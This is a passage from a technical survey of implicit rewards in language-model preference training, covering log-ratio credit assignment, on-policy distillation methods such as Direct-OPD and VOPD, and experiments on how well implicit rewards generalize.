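Computing the log-ratio with the wrong reference policy adds the difference between the right and wrong references' log-probabilities to the target. Small per-token differences add up over long responses. Suppose the wrong reference gives one response a log-probability 0.05 lower per token than the right reference does, and the two references agree on the other response. Over 200 tokens, this shifts the log-ratio gap by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward gap changes by 1, enough to turn a tie into a 73% preference.

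Using a reference policy other than a model's own starting checkpoint is not always harmful, however. Wu and colleagues used an untrained 1.7B model as the reference for a reinforcement-trained 4B model, and the student still gained 25.9 points.

The student's starting policy can also differ too much from the teacher's reference. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) states conditions under which the weak model's log-ratio is proportional to the strong model's true reward, up to a constant. Two of the conditions are that the weak reference policy is proportional to a power of the strong one, and that the same holds for the two models after training. Models of different ability are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. For example, if preference training taught a weak model to write longer answers because its own were too short, the same change could make a student's answers too long.

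### Responses the teacher would never produce

The log-ratio measures proportional change, so it can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001 gives the same log-ratio, 2.3, as raising it from 0.09 to 0.9. The first change may be a side effect of training on other text, yet both contribute equally to the student's target. This is a particular risk in weak-to-strong transfer, because a strong student can write solutions that a weak teacher would almost never produce.

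Feng and colleagues report that if the KL penalty is too weak, the student can drift towards text that has low probability under both the teacher and its reference policy. The log-ratio for such text can be large even when the answers are no better, and in their experiments a higher implicit reward did not reliably mean higher accuracy. ConG reduces this risk by excluding tokens whose probability under the trained weak model is far below that of the most likely token.

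WSPO has no such filter, and its training responses came from a dataset instead of the weak model. It still improved the student in the original experiments, so unfamiliar responses do not always make the target useless. However, the log-ratio alone is not enough to tell when they do. A student can avoid some of this uncertainty by learning from an earlier version of itself, as in Chen and colleagues' DICE method, but then the target contains the student's own errors.

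## Implicit rewards as token-by-token training signals

A score for a finished response doesn't show which parts of it were good. If a model makes one mistake in a 2,000-token solution, reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer typically penalizes all 2,000 tokens. The log-ratio is more detailed because it is exactly the sum of one value per token. WSPO uses only the sum, but since 2024 several methods have trained on the per-token values.

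### Splitting the log-ratio

Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its log-ratio is the sum of theirs:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where the prefix $s_t$ consists of the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. Suppose a model answers the question "What is 7 times 8?" with three tokens:

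| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.223 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 |
| Whole response | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.693 |

Training doubled the probability of the response, so the log-ratios of its tokens sum to $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response for any two models, including two that nobody trained for a goal. The sum alone is therefore not enough to treat each term as credit and conclude that "56" earned the reward and "It" was a small mistake.

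### When a token's log-ratio is credit

One requirement is that the reward itself can be divided. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) states this as an explicit assumption: the reward of a response is a linear combination of rewards for its tokens. The other requirement is that training has reached the optimum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as a separate decision with its own reward $r(s_t, y_t)$ and show that the best policy for the KL-regularized objective then satisfies

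$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected future reward from the prefix $s$, after subtracting the KL penalty, and is zero at the end of a response. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change in $V^*$ from adding it. When the advantages are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(x)$, where $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$ is the same prompt constant as before.

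For example, suppose a model can solve a problem by method A or method B, and the reference policy picks each half of the time. It then reaches the correct answer 90% of the time with A and 10% of the time with B. Only a correct answer earns a reward, which is 1, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy has these log-ratios:

| Response | Choice of method | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
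| B, correct | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| A, wrong | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| B, wrong | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The log-ratios turn a reward given only at the end into a signal for each step. The two correct responses have the same total log-ratio because they earn the same reward. Choosing method A earns nothing by itself, but its log-ratio is positive because it makes a correct answer more likely. A correct answer is unlikely after method B, so the correct answer itself receives nearly all the credit.

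Preference labels for whole responses can't determine how much reward each token earned, because moving some reward from a later token to an earlier one changes neither the total nor any preference. The log-ratio therefore gives one particular division of the credit, the advantage, and is exact only at the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues note that, in practice, how close the learned advantage is to the true one depends on the training data. A word may have a high log-ratio only because preferred responses often happened to contain it.

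The direct evidence for credit assignment in "From r to Q*" is a small number of examples. One compares a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer with an altered version that raises the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and changes the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B model singled out the false details and changed little elsewhere.

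A search experiment gives indirect support. In theory, the response with the highest regularized reward is also the most probable response under the best policy. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones, improved the DPO model's win rate by 10–15% with five beams. With more beams, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimization of an imperfect reward.

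### First uses in reinforcement learning

In the usual form of PPO for language models, the reward model's score arrives at the last token, and earlier tokens receive only the KL penalty. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, fill the gap with the log-ratios of a frozen DPO model. Their method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), gives each token in the policy's own responses the reward

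$$\beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

and adds the score of an explicit reward model at the last token. The first term is the training signal and the second is the KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues include the explicit score to prevent extremely long or short responses.

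They also prove that token rewards can make a good response much easier to find. Suppose there are 10 possible tokens, responses have 5 tokens, and a strong model gives some response a probability of at least 10%. Finding the best response can take 100,000 samples with a score for each whole response, but at most 100 with a score for each token. The proof assumes that the token scores are exactly the strong model's log-probabilities, which a DPO model can only approximate.

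Denser rewards don't necessarily lead to a better final policy. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and there is no explicit reward, the policy that maximizes RTO's reward is the DPO model. To improve on that model, RTO must either weight the DPO term more heavily than the penalty or use the explicit reward.

RTO did much better than DPO when Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, RTO had a length-corrected win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for PPO, 17.4% for DPO and 25.5% for SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference policy. On Arena-Hard, RTO scored 21.4, PPO 15.6, DPO 13.8 and SimPO 15.2. RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the token rewards from that of the explicit reward, although RTO's explicit reward model had only 1 billion parameters and PPO's had 8 billion.

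AlignDistil, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, treats token-level alignment as policy distillation. Feng and colleagues place it among methods that combine distillation with reinforcement learning.

In mathematics, the same decomposition can replace labels for individual reasoning steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a log-ratio only to predict whether whole solutions are correct, then scores each step with the corresponding part of the log-ratio. On the MATH dataset, these scores were better than the baselines, and adding step labels to the training did not improve them further.

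As the policy changes during reinforcement learning, a frozen reward model may become less accurate on the policy's new responses. PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) keeps training the implicit reward model alongside the policy, using labels that mark whether each final answer is correct. It thus fits the implicit reward to these labels and also uses it as part of the policy's training signal.

### Direct On-Policy Distillation

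Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), which Feng and colleagues published in July 2026, needs neither an explicit reward nor outcome labels while it trains the student. Its only signal comes from two versions of a small model, one from before reinforcement learning ($\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}$) and one from after it ($\pi_T$). An update has four steps:

1. The student $\pi_\theta$ writes four responses to each prompt, with at most 2,048 tokens each.
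2. At every position, the method takes the student's 16 most probable next tokens, and both versions of the teacher score them.
3. Each candidate $v$ receives the reward $r_t(v) = \log \pi_T(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s_t)$.
4. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of each candidate in proportion to this reward times the student's own probability for it, while a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ holds the student close to its starting policy $\pi_S$.

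If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and reinforcement learning made that token 1.5 times as likely in the teacher, the weight is $0.6 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.24$. If the student gives another token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher's training halved that token's probability, the weight is $0.3 \times \ln 0.5 \approx -0.21$. Averaging over 16 candidate tokens makes the update less noisy than using only the token the student sampled.

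As a simplification, the method rewards each token only for its own log-ratio. The ideal policy for whole responses would also account for the log-ratios of later tokens. The two approaches agree if the student starts as the teacher's reference policy and $\alpha = 1$. Otherwise, the method can miss a token that has a low log-ratio but leads to better continuations.

#### The difference from ordinary on-policy distillation

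Ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$ at each position of the student's responses, so the student imitates the teacher. This divergence can be split in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v \mid s)}{\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)}\right].$$

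Ordinary distillation therefore maximizes the same log-ratio as Direct-OPD, but its penalty pulls the student towards the teacher's reference policy (the teacher before reinforcement learning), whereas Direct-OPD's pulls it towards the student's own starting policy. The two objectives are identical if the student starts as a copy of the teacher's reference policy and $\alpha = 1$. If the student is already stronger than the teacher, ordinary distillation pulls it towards a weaker model, which explains why the 7B student in the previous section lost accuracy under ordinary distillation but gained it under Direct-OPD.

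Ordinary distillation tends to succeed when the student and teacher increasingly agree on which tokens are most probable. Feng and colleagues measured this agreement during Direct-OPD. It rose when the teacher and student came from the same model family but stayed lower for other pairs, even though those students also improved. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on imitating the teacher.

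#### Results and cost

Feng and colleagues used two pairs of small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had turned R1-Distill-1.5B into JustRL-1.5B, and Nemotron-1.5B into QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B. The students trained on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
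|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B student | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B student | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B student | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| QuestA teacher (reinforcement learning) | 61.8 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B student | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B student | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

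With the JustRL pair, the 4B and 7B students were better than the trained teacher before they learned from it, so imitation can't account for their gains. The QuestA teacher was stronger than both of its students, so that experiment shows that the method works with another teacher, but not that a weak model can improve a stronger one.

Training a student took about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues compare the result for Qwen3-1.7B with that of Polaris, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the same model. Polaris reached a similar score using 32 A100s for at least a week, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours. This comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

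A second experiment includes that compute. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took about 5,100 GPU-hours on R1-Distill-1.5B and about 10,200 on R1-Distill-7B. Training the small model and transferring the change to the 7B model therefore took about half as many GPU-hours as training the 7B model directly, and gave higher accuracy for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. A teacher checkpoint from step 300 transferred a smaller improvement than those from steps 900 to 1,500. In a similar test with Qwen3 models, transfer from a 1.7B model after 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought a 4B student to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same level as direct training.

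#### What the signal depends on

Longer responses provide more training signal, but not all of it is useful. After 40 steps, a Qwen3-1.7B student averaged 48.8% on the two AIME sets when trained on responses of up to about 2,000 tokens and 45.6% with responses of up to 6,000, even though the longer responses had moved it further in the direction of the teacher's change. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long response, the small models are scoring text unlike their own, and their log-ratio there can be large but unreliable. Training on the shorter responses still changed the student's behavior well beyond the 2,000-token limit.

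The theory behind the signal also fits the experiments only loosely. A log-ratio equals a reward, up to scale and a constant that depends on the prompt, if the teacher is the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty. But Feng and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero when they trained their own teachers. Without the penalty, this result doesn't apply, and the size of the log-ratio depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and other training details. For these teachers, the log-ratio is better described as a direction of change that happened to improve accuracy than as an exact reward.

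### Selective supervision

*Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* proposes to address large log-ratios between negligible probabilities by limiting Direct-OPD's training signal to the minority of positions where reinforcement learning changed the teacher's probabilities most.

The selection uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If $P$ and $Q$ are the next-token distributions of the teacher after and before reinforcement learning, and $M$ is their average, then

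$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

The method computes this divergence over the student's 16 most probable tokens, with all other tokens combined into one. It then keeps the 10% of positions in each response where the divergence is highest. The other positions contribute neither a reward nor a KL penalty. This requires no extra model evaluations because Direct-OPD already computes the probabilities.

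Suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 at one position and from 0.0002 to 0.0006 at another, with all other tokens counted together. The log-ratio is 1.10 at both positions, but the JSD is 0.086 at the first and 0.00005 at the second. A small JSD also limits every other change at that position, because no set of tokens can have gained or lost more than $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{JS}}}$ in probability. This limit is about one percentage point at the second position.

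The experiments used the same two teacher pairs and four students. The researchers chose checkpoints by their scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, then tested them on 93 problems from later competitions. Direct-OPD's original results came from AIME 2024 and 2025, so testing on later problems is also a useful check on that method. The table gives average accuracy on the 93 problems.

| Student | Before training | JustRL pair, all positions | JustRL pair, selected 10% | QuestA pair, all positions | QuestA pair, selected 10% |
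|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 37.6 | 38.6 |

Training on all positions raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but by only 1.1 and 0 points for Qwen3-8B, one of the two strongest students before training. Selection added 0.95 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.54) and improved seven of the eight results. The interval reflects the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, because each configuration ran only once.

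Another experiment with Qwen3-1.7B and the JustRL pair helps explain the gain. The researchers ranked the positions in each response by JSD, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate student on each. Training on a random 10% of positions gave a peak accuracy of 51.2% on AIME 2024 and 2025, almost the same as the 51.3% from training on all positions. The group with the highest JSD reached 52.9%. Students trained on any of the three lowest groups ended below their starting accuracy, and training collapsed on the lowest two. Most of the signal is therefore redundant, and training only on positions where the teacher barely changed can make the student worse.

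JSD measures how large a change is but not whether it was right. In one response, the student was about to describe the number 6 as odd or even. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's probability for "odd" by 41 percentage points, so the method kept this position and rewarded the wrong word. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* suggests that checking the outcome could help filter out such cases.

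### Verifiable On-Policy Distillation

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) use such a check for a somewhat different purpose in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*. Their method, VOPD, is for students that learn from a stronger teacher. It increases the weight of the teacher's log-ratio when the teacher tends to favor correct responses and reduces it when it tends to favor wrong ones.

For each prompt, the student generates four responses. A program called a verifier checks each final answer and gives the response a reward $V_i$ of 1 or 0. The method also sums the teacher's token log-ratios over each response to get a total $D_i$. The reference policy in these log-ratios is the student's starting policy $\pi_S$, so if the teacher and student are different models, the log-ratios include all the differences between them, not just the effect of the teacher's reinforcement learning.

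VOPD then computes the correlation $c_x$ between the two scores within the group. To do so, it multiplies each response's two deviations from the group averages, averages these products, and divides the result by both standard deviations. At every position in these responses, the student then maximizes

$$(1+\lambda c_x)\;\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v \mid s)}{\pi_S(v \mid s)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

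With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. The verifier scores only complete responses, but it affects every candidate token because the correlation rescales all the teacher's log-ratios.

#### A negative correlation

Suppose the four responses to a prompt have these scores:

| Response | Teacher's total log-ratio | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
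| 4 | 8 | 0 |

The teacher's log-ratio is higher for the wrong answers. The averages are 5 and 0.5. The products of the deviations from them are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which average −1. The standard deviations are 2.24 and 0.5, so $c_x = -1/(2.24 \times 0.5) = -0.89$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the setting in the main experiments, the weight on the teacher's log-ratio falls from 1 to 0.78.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 80% while the student's starting policy gives it 40%. Ordinary distillation trains the student towards 80%. With the negative correlation, the target is 73%. If the verifier had instead marked responses 3 and 4 as correct, the correlation would be 0.89 and the target would be 86%, above the teacher's 80%.

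So the student still moves towards the teacher when the teacher favors wrong answers, but less far. The verifier's part of the objective pushes the other way, but with $\lambda = 0.25$ the total weight can't fall below 0.75. Reversing the overall direction would require $\lambda$ above 1, and the largest value Shi and colleagues report testing is 0.75.

The correlation is also a noisy estimate. If two of four responses are correct and the teacher's preferences are unrelated to correctness, the correct responses will still have the two lowest log-ratios one time in six.

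#### Results

The teacher was Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning. The students were Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode and Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. ExOPD always goes beyond the teacher by a fixed amount, as if the correlation were 1.

| Method | 4B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 64.7 | 50.9 |
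| Ordinary distillation plus GRPO | 64.8 | 51.0 |
| ExOPD | 65.3 | 52.3 |
| VOPD | 66.4 | 53.3 |

The 4B student ended slightly above the teacher, which averaged 64.2. Adding the verifier's reward as a separate GRPO objective made almost no difference, while using it to rescale the log-ratio gained 1.7 points with the 4B student and 2.4 with the 1.7B student. About half of this gain comes from going beyond the teacher, since ExOPD gains that much by doing so without a verifier during distillation.

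The verifier influenced the extrapolation in only a minority of groups. In the experiments with the 1.7B student, all four responses were correct or all four were wrong in about 65% of groups. The correlation is undefined in these groups, so VOPD uses the same fixed extrapolation as ExOPD, even if every answer was wrong. Its advantage of about one point over ExOPD must therefore come from the remaining groups. Sampling eight responses instead of four slightly reduced the number of groups with an undefined correlation and left accuracy on the AIME sets about the same.

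In groups where the correlation was defined, it was positive on average throughout training but varied widely, and it was negative in a notable minority. This supports adjusting the weight for each prompt. The adjustment is still coarse, because all tokens in a group share the same coefficient. If the teacher usually favors correct solutions to a problem but also favors one wrong step, VOPD also strengthens the preference for that step.

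## How accurate implicit rewards are as judges

VOPD can compare a teacher's log-ratios with a verifier's results because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Most preference data concern summaries, advice and other text that no program can check. For such text, researchers measure how often a reward agrees with preference labels on held-out pairs. Explicit reward models usually do better on this test than implicit rewards trained on the same pairs. One exception was measured on a model's own responses, the case that matters most for bootstrapping.

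### Ranking accuracy

A reward ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response the higher value. Its accuracy over $N$ held-out pairs is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) = r(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%. The two responses answer the same prompt, so neither the missing prompt constant nor $\beta$ affects the result.

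If a reward is used only to label pairs, 70% accuracy means that three in ten labels are wrong. Methods that use reward differences as numerical targets, such as REBEL and WSPO, also need those differences to be the right size, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Accuracy also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Familiar data are new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. In a prompt shift, the prompts come from a different source. In a response shift, the prompts are similar but the responses come from a different model. Preference finetuning itself causes response shifts, because the policy's responses change during training.

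### Accuracy under distribution shift

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, trained both types of reward on the same preference pairs, starting from three instruction-tuned models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. Each training set came from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbot answers. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

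| Model and training data | Familiar, implicit | Familiar, explicit | Shifted, implicit | Shifted, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B, HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B, Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B, UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
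| Mistral-7B, Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On familiar data, the two types of reward model are about equally accurate on average, at 76.7% and 76.6%. On shifted data, the explicit model is more accurate in every row, by 1.0 to 4.9 points and by 2.8 on average. Accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict which type generalizes better. For example, with Gemma-7B and HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points better on familiar data but 2 points worse on shifted data.

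Results on individual datasets were less uniform. When trained on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models (60.1% versus 56.3%). When trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, it scored 6 to 7 points lower than the explicit model on RewardBench.

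Lin and colleagues also tested each kind of shift separately with Gemma-2B. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For a response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests.

These comparisons use the same training data for both types of model, but not the same training length. Lin and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type the best accuracy on familiar data, which were one pass through the data for explicit reward models and two for DPO. This difference could account for part of the accuracy gap on shifted data.

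### One model, two ways to compute a reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause of the gap. They trained both types from the same starting model, with the same preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss, so the two differ only in how they compute the reward.

A language model's score for a possible next token, called a logit, comes from comparing its internal state, or hidden representation, with that token's vector. An explicit reward model instead takes the representation $h_{x,y}$ of the prompt and the complete response, and multiplies it by a single trained vector $u$:

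$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}.$$

The implicit reward uses the token probabilities, so it depends on the exact words of the response as well as on the representations.

To see the effect of this difference, suppose that training changes only the vector $u$ in the explicit model and only the token vectors in the implicit one, leaving the representations fixed. One gradient step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of any other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

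$$\eta\,g\;h_{\bar x,\bar y}^\top\big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong ordering. The reward rises if the new response's representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Representations often capture meaning, so the new response can benefit even if it shares no words with the preferred one.

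In the implicit model, a pair of one-token responses changes only the logits of those two tokens for the same prompt. Suppose one step on the pair "Yes preferred to No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. Suppose also that the representations place "Sure" near "Yes" and "Nope" near "No". With $\beta = 1$, the step could have these effects:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
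|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.726 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.074 | −1.40 | −2.0 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0.134 | −0.40 | 1.6 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.067 | −0.40 | −1.6 |

The explicit model now also ranks "Sure" above "Nope". The implicit reward gives them the same value, because neither logit changed and both tokens' probabilities fell by the same proportion. Razin and colleagues prove that this tie persists however long training continues. With fixed representations and one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens outside the training data stays at exactly 50%. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if their representations differ in the same direction as those of the training pairs.

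With longer responses, an implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing. A training pair's effect on the reward of a new response is a sum over all combinations of a token in the new response and a token in the training pair. Each combination contributes the similarity of the two contexts times a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Suppose that in two similar contexts, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.4. If "yes" appears in the preferred training response, the coefficient is about 0.41 for "yes" in the new response and −0.49 for "sure". Training on one wording lowers the reward of the other because the two compete for the same probability. Likelihood displacement involves a similar competition between tokens.

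### Tests with new wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction by training four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Preferred responses included "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones included "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the responses were reworded with phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", explicit rewards remained 100% accurate, but the accuracy of implicit rewards fell to about 2%. Here training changed all the weights, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed representations.

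This is an extreme case, with only a few short phrases in the training data. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish, and also tested the rewards on mathematics and code. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

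| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
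| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit rewards on all four versions of the UltraFeedback test. The gap was 10.6 points on the original responses. Paraphrasing barely changed it, lowering the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points and that of the implicit rewards by 6.7. Translation narrowed the gap, because it lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 9 to 11 points and that of the implicit rewards by only about 3.

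Razin and colleagues attribute that initial gap to wording too, since new pairs from the same dataset resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but dataset size may also matter. Both types ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so the implicit rewards fit the 2,000 pairs but generalized less well. Lin and colleagues trained on far more UltraFeedback pairs and found gaps of less than 3 points on familiar data.

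After training on RewardMATH, the largest effect was on the mathematics problems from RewardBench, where the explicit models reached 98.8% accuracy and the implicit rewards were close to guessing. Razin and colleagues count this as a change in wording because both datasets contain mathematics. But the datasets may also differ in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence about wording than a test on paraphrases of the same responses would be.

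The implicit rewards did better on code after training on either dataset, and on RewardBench mathematics after training on UltraFeedback. Both types scored slightly below 50% on chat after training on mathematics, so their similar accuracy there means little. Each test set contained only 200 pairs, so an individual model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over six models doesn't remove this error because they all judged the same pairs. The differences of 3 to 5 points on the translated responses are therefore uncertain, but the 22-point advantage on RewardBench mathematics is too large to be sampling error. The theory explains why implicit rewards should have no particular disadvantage on a new subject, but not why they should be better, which Razin and colleagues leave open.

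*RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, also found an implicit reward less accurate than two explicit reward models. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.9% for InternLM2-7B-Reward and 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The three models come from different developers and training pipelines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing the reward implicitly.

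### Explanations the experiments rule out

Another possible explanation is that implicit rewards have a harder task. An explicit reward model only has to recognize good responses, whereas raising a response's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it. If writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, tying the two together could make the implicit reward less accurate.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank correct answers above wrong ones without becoming likely to generate them. This is possible because a log-ratio measures proportional change. If the log-ratio must be 3 higher for every correct answer than for any wrong one, a policy can achieve this while making correct answers at most $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as before. If the reference policy generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy may do so only once in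 50 million and still rank every pair correctly.

They confirmed this with the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. The implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward, given one attempt per graph, produced no correct routes.

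This shows that the need to generate responses can't be a general explanation for lower ranking accuracy. It doesn't show that DPO produces policies as good as those from reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, since a policy has to generate good responses as well as rank them.

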